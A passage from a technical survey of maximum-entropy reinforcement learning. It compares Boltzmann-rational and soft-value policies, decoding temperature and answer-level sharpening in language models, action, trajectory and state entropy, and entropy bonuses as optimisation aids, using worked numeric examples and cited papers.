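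Users usually set T_dec by hand and can judge it by the output. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), low values can cause repetitive loops in reasoning models, and providers usually recommend values from 0.6 to 1. When the probabilities should match real frequencies, users can apply a stricter test by fitting the temperature to labelled examples. For instance, a classifier should be right on 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%. Mattei and Loureiro trace this idea to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, in which a best-fitting value far from 1 shows that the original probabilities were too extreme or not extreme enough.

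### The fork with all three parameters

In the one-or-ten example, the three parameters give these results:

| Chooser | Probability of going right |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 11.9% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 2 | 1.8% |
| Maximum-entropy policy, α = 1 | 57.5% |
| Maximum-entropy policy, α = 0.5 | 15.5% |
| Maximum-entropy policy for α = 1, sampled at T_dec = 0.5 | 64.7% |

The Boltzmann-rational chooser compares the ordinary optimal values of the two rooms, 2 and 0. The maximum-entropy policy at α = 1 compares their soft values, 2 and 2.30, so it is more likely to choose the room with no reward.

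Halving α and halving T_dec move this policy in opposite directions, although both sound like ways to make it less random. Halving α means solving the whole problem again. The soft value of the right-hand room, α ln 10, falls from 2.30 to 1.15, while the left-hand room is still worth 2. Left is now ahead by 0.85, which becomes a gap of 1.70 in the softmax after dividing by the new α.

Halving T_dec keeps the old soft values but doubles the gap between the log-probabilities at the fork, which was 0.30 in favour of going right. This strengthens the policy's existing preference, and average reward falls from 0.85 to 0.71, whereas halving α raises it to 1.69. As T_dec approaches zero the agent always goes right, whereas as α approaches zero it always goes left. Implementations of soft actor-critic often do something similar to sharpening a finished policy when they use the mean action at evaluation.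 Sharpening helps when the most probable action also has the highest ordinary value, which isn't the case here.

### Softmax over optimal values and over soft values

The difference between optimal and soft values matters most in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions by a softmax over Q\*, from a maximum-entropy agent, which uses a softmax over soft Q-values. They point out that a maximum-entropy agent may choose a suboptimal action more often than the best one, which a Boltzmann-rational agent never does.

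If an observer sees the α = 1 agent go right 57.5% of the time and assumes it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the observer will conclude that going right is worth 0.30 more than going left, when it is actually worth 2 less. A different positive β would change the size of this estimate but not its sign.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. If an observer uses the right kind of model with the wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the observer learned it. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model with the wrong α. Any other error in either model can make the ranking wrong, so confusing the two models is more serious than misjudging either model's parameter.

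An observer could tell the models apart by changing the number of worthless actions in the room on the right. A Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 goes right 11.9% of the time whether the room has one action or a hundred. The maximum-entropy policy with α = 1 also goes right 11.9% of the time when the room has one action, but 93.1% of the time when it has a hundred.

Soft values can also describe people who don't value randomness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains that the same softmax rule arises in an econometric model where each option's appeal varies for reasons the chooser can see but the analyst can't. A diner, for example, might prefer a restaurant with ten dishes to one with a single dish, expecting at least one of the ten to appeal on the night. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve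 with a longer upper tail) with scale 1, the best of ten equally good options is on average 2.30 better than a single one. A chooser who plans for this variation and picks the most appealing option on every visit would go right at the fork 57.5% of the time, just like the maximum-entropy agent, so behaviour at the fork alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

Published work doesn't always distinguish the models. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) defines Boltzmann rationality as a softmax over the total cost of whole trajectories. With β = 1, that definition gives a 57.5% probability of going right, while the definition Skalse and Abate use under the same name gives 11.9%. Pitis introduces the formula exp(βQ) as the common basis of exploration rules, soft actor-critic, models of human behaviour and methods that learn from people's preferences. But Q stands for different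 quantities in these applications, and his theorem concerns soft values. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) does distinguish the two kinds of value and policy, labelling them "soft" and "standard" throughout.

The notation is also confusing. Skalse and Abate call β a "temperature parameter", although raising it makes choices less random. Mattei and Loureiro use β for the inverse of the decoding temperature. In *SAGE* (2026), Lee, Kang and Hwang use it for the weight on a KL penalty that keeps a language model close to an earlier version during training, so raising it weakens the effect of the reward. However, they list adjusting the sampling temperature and adding an entropy term as separate ways to encourage exploration.

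### Sharpening tokens and sharpening answers

A gap like the one between 15.5% and 64.7% also appears in text generation. A language model assigns every complete answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Squaring the probability of each complete answer and rescaling favours probable answers. Sampling at T_dec = 0.5 squares and rescales the probabilities of the next token, one position at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it "a common misconception" that the two are equivalent.

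Their proof compares the weight that each method gives to a possible next token. Sharpening whole answers squares the probability of every answer that begins with that token, then adds the squares. Sharpening each token adds the probabilities first, then squares the total. For the first move in the one-or-ten example at α = 1, the weights are:

| Method | Weight for left | Weight for right | Probability of right |
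|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen each step | 0.425² = 0.181 | (10 × 0.0575)² = 0.331 | 64.7% |
| Sharpen whole trajectories | 0.425² = 0.181 | 10 × 0.0575² = 0.033 | 15.5% |

Sharpening the distribution over whole trajectories by squaring their probabilities gives the same result as halving α, because each probability is proportional to exp(total reward / α) and squaring it doubles the exponent. This works because every action has a single known result, as in text, where the chosen token determines the text at the next step.

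Karan and Du give an example with two-token texts. The first token can be *a*, with a single continuation of probability 0.40, or *b*, with two continuations of 0.25 each. The probabilities add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter. Sharpening whole texts with an exponent of 2 gives *a* a weight of 0.16 and *b* a weight of 0.125, so *a* becomes the more likely first token. Sharpening each token squares the first-token totals of 0.40 and 0.50, which gives weights of 0.16 and 0.25 and favours *b*.

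The size of the gap depends on how varied the possible continuations are. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive an exact formula. If k is the exponent, whole-answer sharpening multiplies the odds of token *a* against token *b*, relative to per-token sharpening, by

exp( −(k − 1) × [ H_k(*a*) − H_k(*b*) ] )

H_k(*a*) is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, of the text that could follow *a*. For n equally likely continuations, it is ln n. In the one-or-ten example with k = 2, the factor is exp(−ln 10), or one tenth. This reduces the odds of going right from 1.83 to 0.183, and the probability from 64.7% to 15.5%.

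Tomihari and Sato also show that whole-answer sharpening solves a reinforcement-learning problem. The reward is the log-probability that the original model gives to an answer, and a KL penalty discourages departures from that model. When the penalty weight is 1, the solution squares each answer's probability. Rawlik and colleagues' repeated calculation reached 15.5% in its second round for the same reason, since it used the first policy as the prior and applied the reward again. Whole-answer sharpening is thus closer to changing α than to changing T_dec, even though it needs no further training.

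Exact whole-answer sharpening is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly choosing a random position in a draft and regenerating the text from there. The method accepts or rejects each new version according to its probability under the model, with a correction for how likely the method was to propose it. On mathematics problems, models sampled this way without further training nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning, and they sometimes did better on other tasks, including programming. Tomihari and Sato find that such gains depend on whether the answers to which a model assigns higher probability also tend to be better, so sharpening can't help when the model assigns most of its probability to a wrong answer.

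Lowering T_dec can even make complete texts more varied. Mattei and Loureiro prove that lowering the temperature never increases the entropy of a single choice, but they construct a two-token model in which it can increase the entropy of the whole text. This also happens in the one-or-ten example. Sampling the α = 1 policy at T_dec = 0.5 makes the choice at the fork more predictable but sends the agent more often to the room with ten equally likely actions. The entropy over complete trajectories rises from 2.01 to 2.14.

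Researchers who report the probability of a multi-token output at several temperatures have to apply each temperature token by token. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies which numbers language models pick, and some numbers take more than one token to write. Its program rescales the logits at every position and multiplies the resulting probabilities, because dividing the log-probability of the whole number by the decoding temperature T_dec would give the wrong answer. Storing the logits made it possible to compare 29 decoding settings without running the model again.

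### When the quantities coincide

If there is only one choice and nothing follows it, there are no future values to recalculate. The soft Q-value and the ordinary Q-value are then both equal to the reward, and with a uniform action prior the three parameters are related by

β = 1 / (α × T_dec)

For two actions with rewards of 2 and 0, an observer's model with β = 2, a policy trained at α = 0.5 and a policy trained at α = 1 but sampled at T_dec = 0.5 all choose the worse action 1.8% of the time. The three also agree at the last step of longer problems. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that whole-answer sharpening equals per-token sharpening multiplied by a correction for future text, and that this correction disappears at the final token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes that the two kinds of sharpening also agree at an earlier step if the correction is the same for every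 possible next token. At the fork, they would agree if both rooms had ten equally good actions.

The equality fails with a non-uniform prior, even for a single choice, because T_dec sharpens both the prior and the effect of the reward. With equal rewards and prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first action has probability 0.9 at every α, but sampling at T_dec = 0.5 raises it to 0.988. This difference matters when a pretrained language model serves as the prior.

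Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure models' attitudes to financial risk by asking them to choose between investments with a single token, such as "A" or "B". They show that sampling this token is mathematically equivalent to adding Gumbel noise with scale T_dec to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. If the logits measure utility, then β = 1/T_dec, and the researchers can read utilities directly from models with accessible logits instead of estimating them from repeated choices. The equality would not generally hold if the model wrote out its reasoning first, because T_dec would then also affect every token before the choice.

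All twelve models tested were averse to risk, but their logits didn't behave entirely like fixed utilities. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. With fixed utilities and independent Gumbel noise, the odds between two options don't depend on a third. Adjusting T_dec can't remove this inconsistency, because it rescales every difference between logits by the same factor.

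## Entropy of actions, of trajectories and of visited states

"Maximise entropy" can mean several things. The maximum-entropy objective adds up the entropy of the policy's action choices, but researchers also maximise the entropy of whole trajectories or of the states an agent visits. These objectives can favour opposite behaviour, even when there is no reward.

Suppose an agent moves among eight states in a row. Going right takes it to the next state, and going left returns it to the start. From the eighth state, both actions lead back to the start. An agent that chooses left or right with equal odds has the highest possible action entropy, 1 bit per step (ln 2, or 0.69, in the units used so far). But half its moves return it to the start, so it visits each state half as often as the one before. It spends 50.2% of its time in the first state and 0.4% in the eighth, and the entropy of this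 distribution over states is 1.96 bits. An agent that always goes right has zero action entropy, but it spends an eighth of its time in each state, so its state entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight states.

### Trajectory entropy

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and averaging over trajectories gives

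H(τ) = H(s_1) + E[ Σ H(π(· | s_t)) ] + E[ Σ H(p(· | s_t, a_t)) ]

Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the start state plus the summed entropies of the actions and the dynamics. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a fixed start state, which makes the first term zero. The policy sets the action term directly but affects the dynamics term only through the states and actions it leads to.

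Control as inference compares distributions over whole trajectories, but the only part of the trajectory entropy that remains in its objective is the entropy of actions. The entropies of the start state and of the transitions belong to terms that cancel when the dynamics are fixed.

Levine shows that if the dynamics can vary, the objective includes both the entropy of the full trajectory and the average log-probability of the transitions under the true dynamics. The second term offsets the entropy of any transition left unchanged. Whether or not the dynamics can vary, the objective doesn't reward the agent for seeking out transitions that are already random.

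Adding α times the full trajectory entropy to the reward also rewards the agent for random transitions in the environment. This objective corresponds to a different target distribution, which weights every sequence of states and actions by exp(total reward / α), however unlikely the environment is to produce it.

Suppose that in the one-or-ten example, going right instead leads at random to one of ten rooms, each with a single action that pays 0, so the agent has no choices left after the fork. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy goes right 11.9% of the time, because each room has a soft value of 0. With full trajectory entropy, the random transition adds ln 10 to the value of going right. The agent then goes right 57.5% of the time, just as it did when it could choose among ten actions itself, because this objective rewards randomness in the environment as much as randomness in the agent's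 own actions.

Trajectory entropy is still convenient to compute with. The entropy of a transition doesn't depend on the policy, so it can serve as an ordinary reward in the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = H(p(· | s, a)) + E[ V(s′) ]

When every transition has a single known result, this reward is zero everywhere. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the uniformly random policy is then optimal if every state also has the same number of actions. In the row of eight states, an agent that plans ahead therefore has no reason to head right, because every state offers the same 1 bit of entropy.

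Tiapkin and colleagues also tested a chain of 31 states in which a move goes the wrong way 10% of the time. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy acted almost at random, while maximising the entropy of visited states gave the most even coverage. When they changed the left end of the chain so that reaching it sent the agent to a random state, the policy with the highest trajectory entropy visited the left part more often. Their learning algorithm did not learn to do this without its separate exploration bonus. It kept acting almost at random and rarely reached the ends of the chain, so it had little chance to discover the random transitions at the left end.

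### The entropy of visited states

Let d(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s. State-marginal entropy is the entropy of this distribution:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s)

Researchers average state visits over time in different ways. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses a discount factor to give later steps less weight, while others average over an episode or an unlimited run. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022) sorts earlier algorithms by this choice.

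In their theory, Tiapkin and colleagues instead compute a separate entropy for each step and add them up. An agent that starts in the first of the eight states and always goes right would then score zero, because its position at each step is certain. It scores 3 bits only if we pool the steps before calculating the entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues switched to the pooled version for their chain experiments because the chain's dynamics are the same at every step.

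In general, no fixed per-step reward can replace state-marginal entropy as an objective. Suppose an agent starts each episode by choosing one of two rooms and then stays there. State-marginal entropy is highest when the agent chooses each room half the time. A fixed reward for each room can't make this the only optimal policy, because if one room gives more reward the agent should always choose it, and if both give the same reward every policy is optimal.

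The matching reward would be −ln d(s), which changes with the policy, as the action bonus −ln π(a | s) does. But the action bonus depends only on the choice in the current state, so an algorithm working backwards from the last step can optimise that choice once it has computed the values of later states. The share d(s) also depends on every earlier choice that affects how often the agent reaches s, and the algorithm hasn't yet computed those choices.

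Hazan and colleagues get around this by solving a series of ordinary problems, each with a temporarily fixed reward. Their algorithm keeps a mixture of policies, picks one at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Set the reward in each state to the slope of the entropy, which is −ln d(s) minus a constant, so that rarely visited states pay more.
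3. Find a policy that does well on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and scale down the weights of the others.

The mixture is essential because averaging two policies' action probabilities state by state can give a lower entropy of visited states than the two policies have on average. Choosing one policy at random for each whole run averages their visit distributions instead. Entropy is a concave function of those distributions, so any local maximum is also a global one. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture comes as close to the maximum as desired if the estimates and policies in steps 1 and 3 are accurate enough. They also add a small constant inside the logarithm, because an unvisited state would otherwise have an infinite reward.

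In the row of eight states, suppose the mixture starts with only the uniformly random policy. The reward −log₂ d(s) is then 0.99 in the first state and rises by 1 with each step to the right, reaching 7.99 in the eighth. The best response is the policy that always goes right. Giving this policy half the weight raises the state entropy from 1.96 to 2.75 bits in one round. Later rounds give it more weight, and the entropy approaches 3 bits.

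Their experiments were a proof of concept on two simple control tasks and the simulated four-legged Ant. In all three, the mixture's state entropy rose over the rounds. Counting visits in Ant's 29-dimensional state space wasn't practical, so the algorithm counted them in a coarse seven-dimensional summary that included Ant's position. It therefore aimed for even coverage of the summary, and a different summary would have defined a different goal. The planner for Ant was soft actor-critic, so an algorithm with a bonus for action entropy helped to maximise state entropy.

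### Matching a target distribution

Even coverage isn't always desirable, since some states may be dangerous or irrelevant. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, let the designer specify a target distribution p\*(s) and minimise the KL divergence from it:

−KL(d ‖ p\*) = E[ ln p\*(s) ] + H(d)

When the target distribution p\* is uniform, this objective equals the entropy of the state marginal, up to a constant. It resembles the maximum-entropy objective with ln p\* as the reward, but its entropy term is over visited states instead of actions.

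Lee and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy to visit states to which a second model assigns low probability, and trains that model to predict which states the policy visits. Without further precautions, the two cycle. In a small gridworld, the policy moved to one half of the grid, the model learned to predict this, and the policy moved to the other half. Lee and colleagues stopped the cycling by training each against the average of the other's past versions. The result is again a collection of policies, not just the last one.

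The gridworld also contained a "noisy TV", a state whose transitions could be made more or less random. Matching a uniform target led to even coverage, while exploration methods based on prediction errors or visit counts favoured the noisy state. Maximising action entropy also favoured it, but probably for a different reason. With no reward and four actions in every state, that objective produces a uniformly random policy, so its visits show only where random movement leads.

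State matching and soft actor-critic each trained for about nine hours on a real three-fingered robot hand. State matching turned a knob further and through a wider range of angles than soft actor-critic. Its target distribution was uniform over the knob's angles, so the designers had already chosen which part of the world it should vary.

### How hard each objective is to learn

Tiapkin and colleagues compare how many episodes an agent needs to come within ε of the maximum entropy. Their best upper bound grows as 1/ε² for visited states and 1/ε for trajectories. Under these bounds, making ε ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many episodes for visited states, but only ten times as many for trajectories. The faster rate comes from the softmax policy. A small error in the Q-values changes the policy only slightly, and near the maximum this lowers the entropy by an amount proportional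 to the square of the error. Under the ordinary objective, a tiny error can switch the agent to a different action.

The advantage may not matter much in practice. The faster guarantee's limit on the number of episodes also grows with the eighth power of the episode length and the fourth power of the number of states. For the chain of 31 states with 20-step episodes, it improves on the guarantee for the simpler algorithm in the same paper only at errors below about 10⁻¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms. These guarantees are only upper limits, and Tiapkin and colleagues conjecture that the 1/ε rate is possible for visited states too. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy in that chain was also nearly the random policy, which an agent can follow without learning anything.

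If the dynamics are known and deterministic, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, can calculate the visit distribution without running each new policy to count its visits. They use the eigenvectors of a matrix that combines the dynamics, the action prior and the reward. Each update compares the transitions out of a state with those into it, so the method needs to know which states can precede and follow each state. The calculation initially includes a bonus for action entropy. They remove it by repeatedly using the latest policy as the new action prior, the procedure that Rawlik and colleagues studied. In simple gridworlds, the method achieved about as much entropy as methods that count visits.

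Their target is the entropy of state-action pairs, which equals state entropy plus the average action entropy. In the row of eight states, the best policy goes right between 68% and 85% of the time in the first seven states and chooses each action equally often in the eighth. This compromise scores 3.58 bits, compared with 2.96 for uniformly random actions and 3 for always going right.

### "Exploring" and "keeping options open"

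Informal claims about entropy often leave open which quantity they refer to:

| Claim about an agent | Quantity it needs to maximise |
|---|---|
| It tries a variety of actions | Action entropy |
| Its path is hard to predict | Trajectory entropy |
| It covers the state space evenly | State-marginal entropy |
| It finds out how the environment works | Information about the unknown dynamics |
| It keeps many actions available | Action entropy, with later steps counted as reward |
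| It can still bring about many outcomes | Empowerment |

If "exploring" means reaching distant states, maximizing action entropy alone explores poorly in the row of eight states. The random agent reaches the eighth state about 1/32 as often as the agent that always goes right, and each state added to the row roughly halves the random agent's visits to the last state.

An agent can also cover states evenly without learning about its environment. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a problem with three states in which one action reveals an unknown fact about the dynamics and another leads to a random state. Every policy that maximises state-marginal entropy takes the random action and stays in the state it reaches. The action that reveals the fact has the same result every time in any given world, so it spreads the agent's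 visits less than the random action does. State-marginal entropy can therefore favour random transitions as well, even though it handles the noisy TV well.

They find a similar problem with the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards the entropy of actions and of next states, the same two sums that appear in trajectory entropy. In an example with five states, its best policies run the informative test only a third of the time. (Some researchers propose such path entropy as an agent's only goal.)

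"Keeping options open" can mean keeping many actions available or keeping many outcomes reachable. The maximum-entropy objective rewards entropy over actions, so it favours the room with ten worthless actions. In the eighth state of the row, a random choice between the two actions still receives the full 1 bit of entropy, even though both lead back to the start. Empowerment measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe afterwards. One-step empowerment is zero in the eighth state and 1 bit in each of the others.

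An agent that maximises empowerment may avoid learning. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off a display, or keep the display on and control it with buttons. Every policy that maximises long-run empowerment keeps the display on.

### Trajectory and state entropy in recent work

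Recent papers use "trajectory entropy" in incompatible ways. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) uses it for the policy's action entropy along a trajectory, leaving out the dynamics, and keeps it separate from the reward. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) uses it for the entropy of the action sequence given the agent's state representations. It minimises this entropy to produce simple, predictable behaviour, and so penalises the kind of variety that soft actor-critic rewards.

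Other work moves the entropy bonus from actions to states. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds state entropy to the objective to make policies more robust. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) reviews maximum-diffusion reinforcement learning, which Berrueta and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method rewards the local entropy of the path through state space, and its target is the most random motion that the robot's physical dynamics allow, weighted by reward. High action entropy doesn't guarantee that a robot moves much, because random motor commands can largely cancel out and leave it shaking in place.

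## Entropy as an aid to optimisation

A designer can add an entropy bonus without wanting the agent to act randomly. In that case the goal is still to maximise expected reward, and the bonus is meant to make a good policy easier to find during training. This works only if the bonus does make the search easier and the search ends close to the policy the designer wanted.

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) point out that entropy can help a policy-gradient method only by reducing the noise in the estimated gradient or by changing the objective itself. They picture the objective as a landscape that the algorithm tries to climb, where each point is a setting of the policy's parameters and the height is the expected return.

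### Smoothing the landscape

To rule out noise, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient exactly in a 5-by-5 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and can go right to a smaller reward or down to a larger one. Without entropy, about 25% of random starting parameters led to the policy that goes right. Adding an entropy bonus and reducing it during training cut this to zero. The exact gradient already accounts for every path the agent might take, so the improvement can't have come from collecting better data.

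They then studied the landscape by perturbing the parameters. They picked a random direction, moved a small distance ε forwards and backwards along it, and recorded the two changes in the objective, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. If the objective is roughly quadratic nearby, then

Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 2ε × (slope in that direction)

Δ⁺ + Δ⁻ = ε² × (curvature in that direction)

Repeating this for many directions shows what kind of point the algorithm has reached. At a peak, both changes are negative in every direction, and on a plateau both are close to zero. One test function, −(1 − xy)², has a saddle at the origin. With ε = 0.1, moving either way along the diagonal x = y raises the function by about 0.01, and moving either way along x = −y lowers it by about 0.01. The slope is zero along both diagonals, but the curvatures are +2 and −2 respectively.

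At the policy that goes right, the slope was near zero, the curvature was slightly negative, and none of the sampled directions led uphill. A valley of poor policies separated this policy from the better one. With the entropy bonus, many directions led uphill there. Along the straight line between the two policies, the combination of the bonus and a more random policy replaced the valley with a smooth path, which in some cases rose all the way. The method samples only some directions, so it could miss the ones that matter in a large network. The policies in these experiments had at most hundreds of parameters.

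Ahmed and colleagues also trained the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They set the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian policy directly, with no entropy bonus, and evaluated the policies with σ = 0. On Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster, and their average final reward was two to eight times that of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times the best rate at σ = 0.1, apparently because the curvature fluctuated less during training. On HalfCheetah, σ had little effect on these fluctuations, and every setting reached a similar final reward.

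The robot experiments had five runs per setting. Their gradients came from sampled experience, so a larger σ also changed which actions the robots tried, and we can't separate this effect from smoothing using the rewards alone. The curvature measurements suggest that smoothing is part of the explanation, at least on Hopper. They support acting randomly during training, which a designer can arrange without rewarding entropy.

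### Faster convergence

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, explain why plateaus form. Suppose an agent makes a single decision, and its policy is a softmax over one adjustable parameter per action. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the parameter for action a is

π(a) × ( r(a) − average reward )

If the best action has a very low probability, its slope is very small, however good the action is. In one of their examples, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first climbs towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

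An entropy bonus replaces r(a) in this formula with r(a) − α ln π(a), and the average becomes the average of this new quantity. With α = 0.1, the extra term is 0.46 for an action with probability 0.01 and only 0.006 for one with probability 0.94. The bonus therefore raises the probability of rarely chosen actions before their slopes vanish.

This changes how fast the error shrinks. Let δ be the gap between the current score and the best one. Mei and colleagues prove that the slope is at least cδ without entropy and at least c√δ with it, where c depends on the current policy. If the policy climbs continuously, δ falls at a rate equal to the square of the slope. With c held at its lowest value during training, this gives

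without entropy: δ falls at least as fast as c²δ², so δ ≤ 1/(c²t)

with entropy: δ falls at least as fast as c²δ, so δ ≤ δ₀ exp(−c²t)

where δ₀ is the initial gap. Under the first bound, reducing the error from a thousandth to a millionth takes a thousand times as long. Under the second, starting from an error of 1, it takes twice as long. Mei and colleagues also prove that ordinary softmax policy gradient can't beat the 1/t rate with step sizes up to 1.

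Both results extend to problems with many steps, but they assume exact gradients, a separate parameter for every action in every state, and a starting distribution that includes every state. With entropy, the constant c can also be extremely small, because it depends on the lowest probability that the policy gives any action during training. The two errors also measure different things, because the exponential bound describes progress towards the best maximum-entropy policy.

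Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, study a method that is less prone to plateaus. The natural policy gradient rescales each update according to how much it changes the action probabilities. For a single decision with step size η, the new policy is proportional to

π(a)^(1 − ηα) × exp( η r(a) )

The exponent makes the old policy's influence fade, and if ηα = 1 the method reaches the maximum-entropy optimum in one update. In longer problems, each update multiplies the bound on the error in the soft Q-values by 1 − ηα. Reaching an error of ε takes about (1/(ηα)) ln(1/ε) updates, while in the earlier guarantee for a fixed step size without entropy, the number of updates grew as 1/ε.

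The largest step size the theorem allows is (1 − γ)/α, which makes the factor equal to γ at every temperature. At that step size, the method needs as many updates as ordinary policy iteration, which uses no entropy. Entropy therefore gives a speed-up over other small-step methods, but not over every way of solving a known decision process.

Later papers relax the requirement of a separate parameter for every state and action. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that policies built from a fixed set of features converge at an exponential rate, up to an error that depends on how well the features fit. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, prove an exponential rate for continuous states and actions. They assume that the features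 can represent the soft Q-values exactly, apart from a term that depends only on the state, and that the policy follows the gradient continuously rather than in discrete steps. Neither result covers the neural networks used in soft actor-critic.

### The price of a fixed bonus

Entropy is one of many terms that can make the problem easier to optimise. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, develop a general theory of these terms. A regularised decision process subtracts a penalty Ω from the reward in each state, so that the best achievable value becomes

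V(s) = max over π of [ Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − Ω(π(· | s)) ]

The penalty is strongly convex, so each state has exactly one best choice of probabilities. If Ω is −α times the entropy, the formula gives the soft value. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a process with this penalty is an ordinary one with a modified reward, although that reward depends on the policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) uses the same framework for agents that can't see the full state.

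Different penalties lead to different behaviour. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 0. With α = 1, the entropy bonus makes the agent take the better action 88% of the time. Replacing the bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities makes it take the better action every time. The inference derivation leads specifically to entropy, but the argument that a penalty makes optimisation easier applies to a family of penalties.

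The cost of the entropy bonus follows from two facts. Let J be expected discounted reward and H the discounted sum of entropies, and let π\* be the best ordinary policy and π_α the best maximum-entropy policy. Since π_α has the highest maximum-entropy score,

J(π_α) + α H(π_α) ≥ J(π\*) + α H(π\*) ≥ J(π\*)

The entropy at each step is at most ln |A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so the discounted sum is at most ln |A| / (1 − γ). Rearranging gives

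J(π\*) − J(π_α) ≤ α ln |A| / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 0.01 × 1.386 × 100 = 1.39. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100, so this is a small loss. It would be large in a task where the only reward is 1 at the end.

The actual loss is often much smaller than the bound above. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that in any given problem the loss shrinks exponentially as 1/α grows. For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0 at α = 0.1, the loss is 0.00005, while the bound allows 0.07. The rate depends on the problem, however, and for any α some problems have a loss proportional to α. For example, two actions whose rewards differ by 1.28α lead to a loss of 0.28α.

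Cen and colleagues warn that their fast convergence rate applies to the regularised problem. To come within ε of the best ordinary return, they set the entropy weight α to (1 − γ)ε / (4 ln |A|). At a fixed step size, the number of updates then grows as (1/ε) ln(1/ε), which is no better than the earlier guarantee without entropy.

Müller and Cayci's sharper estimate allows a higher temperature for the same accuracy. With the best choice of α for k updates, the total error falls exponentially in √k. But they also prove that natural policy gradient without entropy eventually converges exponentially in k. So with exact gradients, the theoretical case for entropy is stronger for plain policy gradient, which can get stuck on plateaus, than for natural policy gradient.

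### Penalising changes to the policy

An algorithm can also limit how far each new policy moves from the previous one. Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) does this with the KL divergence between the two. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) relates a penalty on this divergence to the entropy bonus by describing a policy through the share of time it spends on each state-action pair. The average reward is linear in these shares, and both the bonus and the penalty make the problem concave. In optimisation theory, the penalty corresponds to mirror descent, and an entropy bonus whose weight shrinks over time corresponds to dual averaging.

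The penalty on change disappears at the solution, where the new and old policies are the same, but a fixed entropy bonus still rewards randomness there. In a single choice between rewards of 2 and 0 with α = 1, the best policy under a fixed bonus takes the worse action 11.9% of the time, however long training lasts. A penalty on change works like Rawlik and colleagues' repeated calculation. Starting from even odds, it reduces that rate to 0.2% by the third round. After k rounds, the policy is a softmax with temperature α/k, so the penalty has the same effect as gradually lowering the temperature.

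Müller and Cayci prove a version of this for longer problems. If a policy starts at the reference policy and follows the natural gradient of ordinary reward continuously, then at time 1/α it is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty of weight α towards that reference. A fixed bonus therefore has the same effect as stopping the ascent early. If several policies tie for the highest reward, the ascent converges to one that maximises a generalised form of entropy among them, even though the objective contains no entropy term.

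Neu and colleagues show that the exact version of TRPO converges to the best ordinary policy. They doubt that A3C, a policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus, is guaranteed to converge. A3C weights the bonus in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, so the objective changes after every update.

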